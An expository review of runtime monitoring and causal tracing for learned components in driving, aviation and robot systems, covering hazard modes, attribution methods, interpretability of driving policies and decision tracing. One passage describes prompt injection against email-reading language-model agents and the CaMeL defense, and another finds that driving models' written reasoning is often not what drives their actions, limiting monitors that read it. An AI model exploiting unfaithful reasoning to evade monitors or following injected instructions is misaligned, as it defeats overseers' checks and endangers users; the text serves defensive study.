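# Runtime monitors for learned components: tracing how a component's outputs affect a system's decisions

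## Learned components, monitors and the systems around them

A learned component is one part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from training on data. Examples include the network that finds pedestrians in a driverless car's camera image, the network that locates the runway for an aircraft on approach, and the model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid to doctors treating sepsis. Each works alongside conventionally engineered parts, such as sensors, ordinary software, and brakes or control surfaces, and often a human operator. A runtime monitor observes such a system in operation and raises an alarm when a stated condition fails or is likely to fail. The alarm triggers a mitigation, which is any action the system takes to prevent harm. The system may discard the suspect output, brake, or hand over to a fallback controller that is simpler and better verified than the learned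 one.

Engineers of safety-critical software normally write a specification, build to it and verify the result against it. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by specialists from the aircraft, rail and car industries, that this is hard for learned components because data determine what they do, rather than instructions as in a classical algorithm. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, and if somebody could, there would be little reason to train a network to recognise one. Testing alone is not a practical substitute. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for the American defence research agency DARPA, cited a RAND estimate that traditional testing would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and 6 billion dollars.

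The day after that briefing, DARPA (2017) announced the programme behind it. The programme popularised the term "learning-enabled component" (LEC), which much of the literature uses for a learned component. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page defines an LEC as any component that acquires and updates the knowledge behind its behaviour through learning, including components that go on learning in service. (Delseny and colleagues consider only components whose training ends before deployment.) DARPA wanted "continual assurance", in which engineers establish safety provisionally at design time, then keep monitoring and re-evaluating it in operation. Neema gave the example that engineers can assure the safety of a system in which a driver's pedal sends an electronic signal to the brakes, but not if a camera, a trained network and an adaptive controller replace the driver.

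### One output on its way to the brakes

Suppose a car is approaching a junction with a stop sign. The camera produces a frame, about six million numbers in high definition, and conventional software evens out the light and shrinks the image. The detector, which is the learned component, draws a box around each object and labels it, for example as "car" or "stop sign". A tracker links each object's boxes across successive frames and gives the object a position and a speed. A predictor extrapolates where the moving objects will go, a planner computes a path and a speed for the car, and a controller turns the plan into brake pressure. Everything that uses the detector's output, directly or through other parts, is downstream of it.

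Designs differ in how they divide functions between components. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe a platform in which one object database serves as both tracker and predictor. Its capacity is finite, so it has to merge and discard objects, and a correct detection can still be lost downstream. Other sensors and route planning also feed into the same decision. End-to-end designs use a single network to map sensor data directly to steering or braking, with no labelled intermediate components to trace. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems to the Systems Engineering Lifecycle*, judged modular designs more common in industry and government at the time.

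A simpler version of the pipeline appears in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, from a project under DARPA's programme. Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues built an emergency-braking system in a driving simulator. One network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from the camera image. A second learned component takes that distance and the car's own speed and outputs a braking force twenty times a second. The car starts about 100 metres from a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h and should halt between one and three metres short of it. Engineers can rarely isolate one component's effect this clearly, but they can here because rain in this simulator changes the camera image without affecting the car's physics. If heavier rain changes where the car stops, then, other things being equal, the change came through the distance estimate.

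The braking example also shows that a component's outputs can affect its later inputs. If the network overestimates the distance, the controller brakes too gently, the car ends up closer and faster than it should be, and the camera takes the next image from that worse position. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) describes the same loop for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. At each time step, a network estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centreline. The software computes a steering command from that estimate, the command moves the aircraft, and the new position determines what the camera records next. Control engineers call this a closed loop. It makes testing harder, because a fixed set of recorded images cannot contain the images that the component's own mistakes would have produced.

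### Error, decision and hazard

Errors, changed decisions and hazards are easy to confuse. An error is a wrong output from the component on a particular input. A changed decision is an action by the whole system that differs from the one a correct output would have led to. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm.

An example from Sharifi and colleagues shows the difference between an error, a changed decision and a hazard. A car's detector labels a horse-drawn carriage ahead as a truck, and the car keeps a safe distance from it. The detector has made an error, but there is no hazard. The car's decision may have changed slightly or not at all, depending on whether the planner leaves a different gap behind trucks. The same wrong label might matter in a different system. For example, a predictor that expects the object to pull away at a truck's speed could let the car close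 in on a walking horse.

Many errors never affect a decision. The detector of Paterson and colleagues produces a result for every frame, so the decision component has many chances to register each stop sign. Missing the sign in one frame has no effect, but missing it in a long run of frames makes the car drive through the junction without stopping. A changed decision is also not always hazardous. A car that stops for a nonexistent sign loses a few seconds on an empty road, but in traffic it could be hit from behind. Ellis and colleagues make the related point that errors differ in severity, since an unnecessary stop usually does far less harm than a missed pedestrian.

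The taxiing aircraft allows the distinction in numbers. The safety requirement is that it stay within 5 metres of the centreline. Sharifi and colleagues define a safety metric

y = |actual distance from the centreline| − 5 metres,

which is negative while the requirement holds and reaches zero when the aircraft violates it. The component's error is a different quantity, the gap between the estimated distance and the actual one. An aircraft exactly on the centreline whose network is wrong by 2 metres has an error of 2 and a comfortable y of −5. An aircraft 4.9 metres off the line with a perfect estimate has an error of zero and a y of −0.1. A monitor that measured only the component's error would rank these two situations the wrong way round.

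Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the confusion. Dependability engineers use "fault" for the presumed cause of a failure, in which the system no longer performs its function, and some use "fault" and "error" interchangeably. Delseny and colleagues warn that "error" has another meaning in machine-learning theory, the distance between the function a model has learned and the one it should have learned. This distance is a property of the model and gives little information about any single frame.

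### Hazard contribution modes

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies the ways in which a component's output can lead the wider system into a hazardous state. If errors can be harmless, a safety analysis should start there rather than from a list of the component's errors. The classification depends on whether the output was expected, meaning that it matches what engineers anticipated from validation, and whether it was accurate, meaning that it is close enough to a reference such as the true label or the best available action. Combining the two distinctions gives four hazard contribution modes.

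This scheme separates accuracy from safety by setting three thresholds on the scale of possible error. An output is accurate if its error is within the accuracy bounds. An output outside those bounds that still meets its requirement is imprecise but operationally acceptable, and one that doesn't meet its requirement has failed. The safety threshold depends on the state of the whole system and can fall anywhere on the scale, so even an accurate output can be unsafe.

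Their example of the expected and accurate mode is a lane-keeping function on a road where workers have removed or temporarily moved the markings. The component correctly locates the old line and measures the distance to it, but the car drifts into the neighbouring lane. The same function can show the expected mode with error on an ordinary road. Small inaccuracies from sensor placement, preprocessing and the fusion of several sensors add up until the lane boundary seems farther away than it is, and a correction meant to keep the car in its lane steers it out.

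The example of the unexpected and accurate mode is a drone that has learned collision avoidance by reinforcement learning. In many encounters, banking left is legitimate and maximises its reward. But when another aircraft appears head-on at short range, the rules of the air require both to bank right, and a drone that banks left turns into the other aircraft's path. The unexpected mode with error is the most familiar. In the example, a pedestrian in dark clothing stands against a dark background in poor visibility. The detector misses the pedestrian, despite good average scores in validation, and the brakes stay off.

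Engineers have long used failure modes and effects analysis, in which they list how each part can fail and work out the consequences. Smith and colleagues intend their modes to be used alongside it. Some failure modes don't contribute to any hazard, and a component can produce a hazardous output without failing, as in the examples of the removed lane markings and the drone. A monitor that checks only whether the component's output is correct would miss both examples.

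They also expect prevention during development to deal with most of the expected modes, and rely mainly on runtime detection and recovery for the unexpected ones. The distinction between expected and unexpected modes seems less secure than the one between accurate outputs and errors. They class their lane-marking case as expected, but its cause is a condition missing from the training data, which is close to how they explain unexpected behaviour, and they acknowledge that the causes overlap. They also call the error scale a simplification. A misread label has no obvious magnitude, and someone has to set each component's safety threshold by dividing the whole system's threshold among the parts.

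### From a hazard to a requirement on the detector

The AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) sets out how to make that division. Paterson and colleagues describe six stages, which cover the component's scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage adds to a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe to operate in a given setting.

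In the worked example, the hazard is a car that fails to stop at a stop sign. The analysis first sets how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing that figure by the number of signs in that distance gives the tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The frame rate and the decision component's logic determine how many frames the detector must get right to meet that probability, and the car's top speed and worst-case braking determine the distance at which those frames begin. The resulting requirements are that the detector must find any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

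The figures are illustrative, but they show how much a component's requirement depends on the parts around it. At twenty frames a second, a false-detection rate just under 1% still means a phantom stop sign about every five seconds on average. That is tolerable only if the decision component waits for several detections before it brakes. If engineers check the 95% figure as an average over a large pool of test frames, a detector passes even when it misses one sign in twenty in every frame where that sign appears, and a car relying on it would drive through junctions without stopping. This is a practical concern because fog, a sticker or an overhanging branch tends to spoil consecutive frames.

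Next, engineers translate the requirements into terms that suit a trained model. In this case, the model must achieve a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, sign obstruction and sign damage. Mean average precision combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes into a single score. Because this score stands for three requirements, Paterson and colleagues ask for evidence that meeting the threshold satisfies all three.

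AMLAS addresses operation in its last stage. Online monitoring evaluates the component against its requirements while it runs, and a violation should trigger a recovery, such as switching to an alternative component. Offline monitoring checks whether the requirements themselves are still right. Paterson and colleagues cite a decision-support system for prostate cancer, where deployment exposed a hazard missing from the original analysis. The system could give a correct positive classification but mark too little on the accompanying tissue map. A check on the classification alone would have missed this. Paterson and colleagues also list as an open question how to build monitors that keep the requirements and the verification evidence valid throughout a system's life.

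### What a monitor can observe

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, say that a safety monitor's job includes both detection and recovery, and that the monitor should be simple because its reliability depends on simplicity. Recovery may be an emergency stop or a switch to a less efficient but trustworthy component. The Simplex architecture, for example, pairs an advanced controller with a verified one. The monitor must raise the alarm early enough for the recovery to work.

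A monitor can use the component's inputs, the activations inside the network, and the component's outputs. The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) classifies research in the field this way. A monitor can also use the state of the system and its surroundings, such as speed, weather and the paths of nearby vehicles. Sharifi and colleagues consider this information indispensable, because without it a monitor can't distinguish a harmless error, such as the carriage misread as a truck, from a dangerous one. In practice, the activations are often inaccessible, because companies that assemble vehicles buy many components from suppliers and receive neither the training data nor the network's weights.

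The monitor does not have the correct answer to check the detector's output against. Anyone can count the detector's mistakes during testing because a person has labelled each image, but nobody has labelled a frame that reached the car 50 milliseconds ago. Sometimes another instrument can provide the correct answer, or enough of it. A factory robot can compare its braking distance with a laser's reading of the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the taxiing aircraft can calculate its actual distance from the centreline using satellite positions. Ferreira and colleagues explain why a laser is not enough for an emergency-braking system in traffic. It detects an obstacle but cannot distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it need only slow a little, and a car that stopped for every obstacle would be of little use.

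In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) see no straightforward alternative to a deep network that could serve as an independent check for camera-based tasks of this kind. The network's own confidence score cannot fill that role because it can be high when the answer is wrong. Monitors therefore rely on indirect signs of trouble: conditions outside those the system's designers intended, inputs unlike the training data, or patterns that tend to accompany this particular model's mistakes. These signs do not always coincide with errors, since a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one.

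## Why the influence of a deep network is hard to trace

An engineer who knows that the detector got a frame wrong must still find out how the mistake affected the car. With conventional software, the engineer can usually do this by reading and testing the code. A deep network makes it much harder, partly because of its inner workings and partly because of what the rest of the system does with its output.

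### No intermediate steps to inspect

Engineers of conventional software divide a requirement into smaller ones until each applies to a piece of code that someone can read and test. If a car must begin braking within 200 milliseconds of a pedal press, the sensor, the data link and the control routine each get a share of that time, and when braking starts late, an engineer can measure which of them overran. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) explains that established safety standards assume requirements can be divided this way. Learned components lack a clear specification, so developers often use human performance as the standard instead. In medicine, that performance varies between clinicians, who may also disagree about the best treatment.

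A stop-sign detector contains no routine for detecting redness or eight-sided shapes. Training adjusts millions of weights together to reduce the error in the final labels, without assigning subtasks to particular layers or neurons. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) gives the usual explanation that networks learn more features than they have dimensions and store them in overlapping combinations of neurons. A safety case can include a requirement about partly covered signs, but engineers have to test the network as a whole because no identifiable part of it is dedicated to meeting that requirement.

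Runtime monitors usually check conditions on state variables, such as whether a force is below a limit. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot arm working from camera images may have no variable for "the gripper is holding the object". An engineer can train a classifier to supply that variable, but the classifier makes its own errors, and each new concept may need another classifier.

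### Thresholds and fusion

A network's output is usually a continuous number, while many of the decisions that depend on it are yes-or-no. Suppose the detector reports a stop sign only when its confidence score is above 0.5. If a slight change in the light lowers the score from 0.51 to 0.49, the detector stops reporting the sign to downstream components, whereas a drop from 0.99 to 0.51 has no effect. The planner may also have its own threshold, such as a minimum number of detections before it brakes.

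Sensor fusion can do the opposite and absorb a large error. A common method averages two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. Suppose the camera network places a stopped truck 40 metres ahead and the radar places it, correctly, at 30 metres. If the typical errors (standard deviations) are 3 metres for the camera and 0.5 metres for the radar, the weights are 1/9 and 4. The camera then contributes 2.7% of the combined estimate, so its 10-metre error moves that estimate by only 27 centimetres. But if the radar loses the truck, the full 10-metre error reaches the planner. The network makes the same error on the same image in both cases, but its influence is 37 times larger when the radar loses the truck.

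### Errors that persist

The stop-sign pipeline gives the car many chances to register a sign, which makes a 5% miss rate per frame sound harmless. Suppose the car fails to stop only if the detector misses the sign in ten consecutive frames. If misses are independent of each other, the probability that a given ten frames are all misses is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

Now suppose that each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, because whatever spoiled one frame is still there in the next. The probability becomes

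0.05 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.019, or about 2%.

Both detectors can have the same average miss rate. The second one's misses come in runs of ten frames on average, so it misses 5% of frames overall if a successful detection is followed by a miss about once in 190 frames. The two detectors look the same in a test on shuffled frames. At twenty frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers the last 80 metres before a junction in about 115 frames. A run of ten or more misses occurs in roughly one approach in five if misses are persistent, compared with about one in 100 billion if they are independent.

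Persistence also makes it unclear which frame caused the decision. In a run of exactly ten misses, correcting any one of them would have made the car stop, so every frame was decisive. In a run of thirty, correcting one frame still leaves at least fifteen misses in a row, so the car would not have stopped. No single frame was decisive, although together they sent the car through the junction. Someone who examined one frame at a time would wrongly conclude that the detector had no influence.

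### Errors that change the next input

In a closed loop, the effect of an error also depends on how the system responds over the following steps. Take the taxiing aircraft, and suppose for simplicity that each steering command removes a fifth of the estimated distance from the centreline. If x is the actual distance and e is the error in the estimate, the next distance is

x − 0.2(x + e) = 0.8x − 0.2e.

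A 2-metre error at a single step moves an aircraft on the centreline 0.4 metres off it. This deviation shrinks to 0.32 metres at the next step and then to 0.26. If the error stays at 2 metres, the first step is the same, but the aircraft ends up 2 metres off the line and remains there. The error may also grow with distance from the centreline, perhaps because most of the training images came from near it. If the network reports the aircraft as 1 metre to the left when it is 2 metres to the right, and is wrong by the same proportion elsewhere, each command increases the actual distance by 10%. An aircraft that starts 1 metre off the line then passes the 5-metre safety limit after 17 steps.

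A recording can't show what would have happened if one of the network's estimates had been right. To find out, engineers need either a simulator to supply the missing images or a statistical model (such as a Markov model) of how errors and system states affect each other.

### Networks without interfaces

All of this assumes that the component produces an output engineers can observe and, if necessary, replace with the correct answer to see whether the decision changes. End-to-end driving networks often have no such output, and Motzkus and Bernhard note that debugging them has become a cycle of collecting data and retraining, guided mainly by best guesses. Vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements or a car's path, often lack one too. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action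 Models*, contrast them with classical robotics, where engineers can consult explicit models of the robot's geometry, dynamics and control.

Some designers add outputs for people to inspect, such as a map of occupied space or a forecast of other vehicles' motion, but Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues object in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) that such outputs don't identify the internal features the planner uses. Even a list of the network's sensors can be misleading. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the backward-facing camera from the input of iPad, an end-to-end driving network, the internal features they were monitoring did not change, apparently because the network had learned to drive without that camera.

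### Feature attribution

Feature attribution methods assign each input, such as a pixel or a patient's heart rate, a number for its contribution to one output of a model. The simplest methods use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). For a deep network that takes images, software computes the gradient with one backward pass from the chosen output to the pixels and displays it as a heat map called a saliency map. The gradient can miss important pixels when the output is saturated. If a detector's score for a stop sign is already near its maximum, small changes to the sign's pixels hardly change the score, so the gradient there is close to zero even though those pixels are the reason for the detection.

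Shapley values avoid this by removing inputs altogether. They come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Here the inputs are the players and the model's output is the proceeds. The value for input i is its average effect over every order in which the inputs could be added:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other inputs, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. Suppose a detector's stop-sign score is 0.1 with a blank image, 0.3 with only the sign's colour, 0.5 with only its outline and 0.9 with both. Colour adds 0.2 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The outline's value is 0.5 by the same method. Together they account for the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

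The number of sets doubles with each added input, so software has to approximate the values for images. Someone also has to choose whether an "absent" patch of an image is grey, blurred or filled in from its surroundings, and the values depend on that choice. In *Interpretability techniques*, guidance from an assurance programme at the University of York, Ward advises engineers to ask whether an explanation covers one decision or the whole model, and whether it represents the model faithfully or only approximates it.

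In the example, the Shapley values explain why one score in one frame is 0.9 rather than 0.1. Whether the car brakes also depends on the detection threshold, the frames that the tracker has already processed, the other sensors and the planner. Extending the gradient through those parts does not help much, because the gradient is zero on either side of a hard threshold. An engineer could compute Shapley values for the braking command itself, but each evaluation would require rerunning the whole pipeline and, in a closed loop, the whole drive.

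### Tests of attribution methods

A convincing heat map might come from a method that would highlight the stop sign whatever the network had learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes two tests for this problem. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and checks whether the maps change. The second compares the maps of a normally trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. Maps that barely change can't help anyone debug the model. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps proved independent of both the weights and the training data. These methods alter the gradient as it passes back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. *Sanity Checks for Saliency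 Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests from image classifiers to detectors like the one in the stop-sign example.

Later work partly defended the methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, for every method it tested that leaves the gradient unaltered, the maps change when the weights are randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the original test depends on the images and the task. In its experiments, each picture contains several objects, but only one determines the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlight that object, and their maps differ visibly from those of a random network. So a method can fail the original test and still be useful. Passing is also weak evidence, since a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong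 about them, and nobody knows what the correct map would be for a real photograph.

The impossibility results are harder to answer with a better experiment. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output, as the Shapley values did above. Linearity means that the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Suppose a detector's only input is a sign's contrast, and its score is 0.1 at zero contrast and 0.9 at the present contrast. Completeness forces the attribution to be 0.8, whether the score is still rising with contrast at this point or peaked earlier and is now falling. The theorem extends this problem to many inputs. For a sufficiently varied class of models, inferring a model's local behaviour from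 its attributions alone is no better than guessing.

Despite the theorem, an engineer can still answer the question directly by changing the contrast and running the network again. A stronger objection is that the theorem covers every possible model in the class, and trained networks may be better behaved than the worst of them.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of inputs by importance when the inputs are correlated. Brake lights ahead and a red traffic light often appear together, so two networks could drive equally well with one depending mainly on the brake lights and the other on the traffic light. A faithful ranking would order these inputs differently for each network, so it couldn't also be stable from one network to the other. A method can avoid this conflict only by leaving the two inputs unranked relative to each other. An engineer who retrains a network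 and gets a different ranking can't assume that the system will drive any differently.

Attribution is still useful during development. Jia and colleagues applied attribution methods to a model that advises on weaning patients from mechanical ventilation. Such explanations let clinicians check whether a model's predictions rest on valid clinical factors, which partly makes up for the missing specification. Jia and colleagues conclude that the methods can contribute evidence to a safety case but are not enough to assure safety.

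### Inside driving and robot policies

Attribution to pixels gives the location of whatever affected an output, but not what the network represents there. Recent work on driving and robot policies therefore looks at the activations inside the network, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small additional network that rewrites a vector of activations x as

x ≈ Dz,

where the columns of D are directions in the activation space and only a few entries of z are non-zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, will correspond to something a person can name.

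Motzkus and Bernhard trained one with 256 features on GTRS, a driving network that scores candidate trajectories separately for progress, collisions, traffic lights and other criteria. To measure a feature's influence, they set it to its average value and recorded how much each score changed. Features that responded to a car ahead affected every score, including the one for obeying traffic lights. Cars queue at red lights, so the network had probably learned to treat a queue as a sign of a red light. This suggests testing the network at a red light with no car in front.

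They also set three features with broad, apparently harmful influence to zero. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the original network without the autoencoder. The score for staying within the drivable area improved most, from 0.746 to 0.875, while progress along the route fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The intervention clearly changed the driving, but part of the gain could come from more cautious driving. Setting three arbitrarily chosen features to zero for comparison would have made the case stronger.

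Gagvani and colleagues studied a network that chooses among fifty trajectories using one front camera, the car's recent motion and a route command (left, right or straight). Groups of features matched the route command in 98.3% of scenes, which is less impressive because the command is one of the network's inputs. Their image edits are more informative. Changing a green light to red, with everything else fixed, shifted a small set of features and changed the chosen trajectory from going forward to a full stop. They then amplified individual features that had responded to added stop signs, pedestrians or red lights and measured the effect on braking. The direction of this effect matched the feature's response to the image in 61% of cases, compared with about half by chance. The correlation between the two was 0.172, so the response accounted for about 3% of the variation in the effect. All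 of these tests were open-loop, meaning that the network's choices did not affect later images.

Robot studies have gone further, because researchers can let the robot act on the altered activations. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a policy's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot was attempting another. With π0.5, a VLA model, the simulated robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. They repeated the experiment on a physical arm, moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper even if nothing was there. The inserted activations therefore encoded a movement to fixed coordinates. Grant and colleagues suggest this is why such policies fail when someone moves an object slightly. But without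 the inserted activations, the policy went to the object's new position, which suggests that it normally updates the coordinates from the camera image before the layers that the experiment overwrote. The effect was much weaker in two other models, at 52% and 57%.

Other results from the same study show how easily an engineer could misjudge influence from the inside:

- A simple classifier could read the type of instruction from the models' late layers with over 99% accuracy, but the instruction often had little effect on behaviour. Told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 96.7% of 30 trials.
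- Removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, probably because several features carry the same information. As with the thirty missed frames, removing one cause at a time can make a real influence look like none.
- An autoencoder that averaged over the steps of a planned movement reproduced more than 95% of the variance in π0.5's activations. When the policy ran on the reconstructed activations, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because the averaging had erased the difference between approaching an object and gripping it.

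Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, also warn against assuming that a policy's features separate into clean concepts. They start from events in the robot's recorded behaviour and look for features that match those events. *RoboIRS* (2026) uses a classifier trained on activations from successful and failed runs to find a direction, then adds that direction to the activations as the robot works. Failure detectors for robot policies use similar signals to raise an alarm.

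### Reasons that a model states

Some VLA models for driving write out their reasoning before they produce a trajectory, for example that they will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing. If the trajectory depended on this text, the text would restore something like an interface that a monitor could read.

The evidence so far is mostly discouraging for monitors that rely on a driving model's written reasoning. Song and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with and without such reasoning. Leaving it out changed the planning scores only slightly, whereas leaving out the car's own motion and the navigation command lowered them a lot. A model can therefore learn to plan without the text, but one trained with the text might still use it. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action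 Models through Counterfactuals*, tested that by editing the reasoning of four trained models. They might change "nudge left" to "nudge right" and then let the model generate a trajectory from the edited text. Because any change of wording can alter the output slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. The remaining effect was small compared with that of blanking the cameras. That is a drastic change, so the comparison does not rule out some influence, but a monitor that relied on the text would often be checking something other than the cause of the manoeuvre.

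*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on questions about which objects in a scene affect the car and what would happen if those objects changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered better did not predict better trajectories for the altered scenes, although with so few models the comparison could only have shown a strong relationship. When told to suppose that a scene had changed, most models either overreacted or kept to the trajectory they had planned for the original scene.

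## Tracing a decision back to a component

The messages between modules are a more promising place to look for the cause of a decision than the inside of a network. In a car with modular driving software, the detector affects the planner only through the messages it publishes, so a complete record of those messages contains everything the detector contributed to the drive. Further analysis is needed to determine which of those contributions affected a decision.

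### Records

Much of the research on tracing uses Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo's modules publish their outputs as messages on named channels, and each module reads the channels it needs. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) reports that modules usually run at least ten times a second and that a single planning message can hold more than a thousand numbers. Even at ten runs a second, a simulated drive of one or two minutes produces 600 to 1,200 outputs per module to examine.

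To trace a decision, an engineer needs a time stamp on every message, the version of the software and of the trained weights, and a link from each output to the inputs behind it. Time stamps alone do not provide that link. Suppose the detector publishes at 0.00 and 0.10 seconds, and the planner starts a computation at 0.11 seconds. If the second message takes 30 milliseconds to arrive, the planner uses the first, and an engineer who matches messages by time will examine the second by mistake. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024), a diagnostic tool for Apollo, divides a recording into slices of 0.08 seconds and reuses a module's previous message for any slice in which the module published nothing. This gives a reasonable guess about which message the planner used, but an engineer can be certain only if the planner logs an identifier for each message it reads.

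The detector's version matters because retraining may change how it handles the same frame, so a replay with the wrong weights tests a different system.

Legal requirements for recorders are much less demanding. UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, requires the car to log events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and collisions, with time stamps and an identifiable software version. Investigators can use this log to establish whether the driver or the system was in control. The log does not have to include the messages between modules, and without them investigators cannot connect a collision to the detector. Storage is not the main obstacle to recording these messages, at least when they exclude raw sensor data. Thirty seconds of driving took up about 30 megabytes in *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024),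 another diagnostic tool.

Investigators may also depend on the manufacturer for whatever records exist. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the company gave the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) a summary of the data and a playback of the sensor information. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the driving system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a log of reported faults would have been empty.

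### Provenance and information-flow labels

One way to obtain the missing links is to label each output when a module produces it. Every later computation copies the labels on its inputs to its result. When the car brakes, the labels on the braking command list every detection, map entry and speed reading used to compute it. Security engineers use a version of this method, called taint tracking, to find out whether data from an untrusted source reaches a sensitive operation.

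Developers have recently applied the technique to software agents built on language models. An agent that reads email and can send files is open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text the agent reads. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, has a language model turn the user's request into a program before the system reads any untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. If a recipient's address came from an email rather than from the user, a rule can stop the agent from sending the file.

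The interpreter tracks labels outside the language model because any word of the model's input may affect any word of its output. Cautious tracking inside the model would therefore have to give the output the labels of everything the model read. Detectors and learned predictors have the same problem. An object tracker that carries information from frame to frame makes it worse, because after a few seconds almost every command carries almost every recent label. Feng and colleagues also consider taint tracking too heavy for systems with limited computing power, so they use a coarser graph of which modules write to and read from which channels.

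Even perfect labels would show only that the system used an output, not how much it mattered. In the earlier fusion example, the braking command carries the camera's label whether the camera contributes 2.7% of the distance estimate or all of it. If a detector misses a stop sign, the command to drive on carries the label of the detector's object list along with the labels of everything else the planner read, so the labels don't single out the detector. Labels are therefore most useful for ruling components out. If tracking is complete and a command does not carry a component's label, that component did not contribute to the command.

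### Replacing one module's output

To find out whether an output contributed to a violation, engineers can replay the event with the correct output in its place and see whether the violation disappears. Wan and colleagues point out that deleting the output would not work, because the next module needs it as an input and would stop functioning properly.

Their tool takes the correct outputs from the simulator. The simulator already has the true position of every object, the path each one will follow and the car's own location, so it can supply perfect perception, prediction and localisation. For perfect control, it moves the car exactly along the planned path. There is no such substitute for the planner, because nobody has a planner that is guaranteed to find the best path in the time available. (Anyone who had one would not need to debug the old one.) The algorithm gets around this by testing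 the planner first:

1. Replace every module except the planner with its perfect substitute and rerun the drive. If the violation still occurs, return the planner as the cause.
2. Otherwise, restore the original modules and replace perception alone. If the violation disappears, return perception.
3. If it does not, do the same for prediction, then control, then localisation.

The published pseudocode leaves perception out of the first step, although the accompanying text includes it. This matters because a rerun with faulty perception still in place could fail and wrongly implicate a sound planner.

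If the tool traces the violation to a module other than the planner, it searches for the latest moment from which correcting that module's outputs would still have prevented the violation. It uses binary search, so a thousand candidate moments need about ten reruns. Because the tool corrects every output from the chosen moment onward, it can handle the run of thirty missed frames from the previous section, where correcting any single frame changed nothing. Binary search assumes that starting the corrections even earlier would also have worked, which is plausible but not certain in a closed loop. For the planner, the tool returns the first plan that itself breaks a driving rule.

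Two runs of the same scenario are never quite identical, so the tool matches outputs by the car's position, speed and acceleration rather than by time. Wan and colleagues tested it on eight real bugs and on faults they injected into each module to produce five kinds of collision. It found the right component every time, and the right message in every case except one control fault, where the matching failed because the replay never returned to the original state. Each diagnosis took about twenty minutes or less, while a researcher on the team often needed half a day or more to understand one drive.

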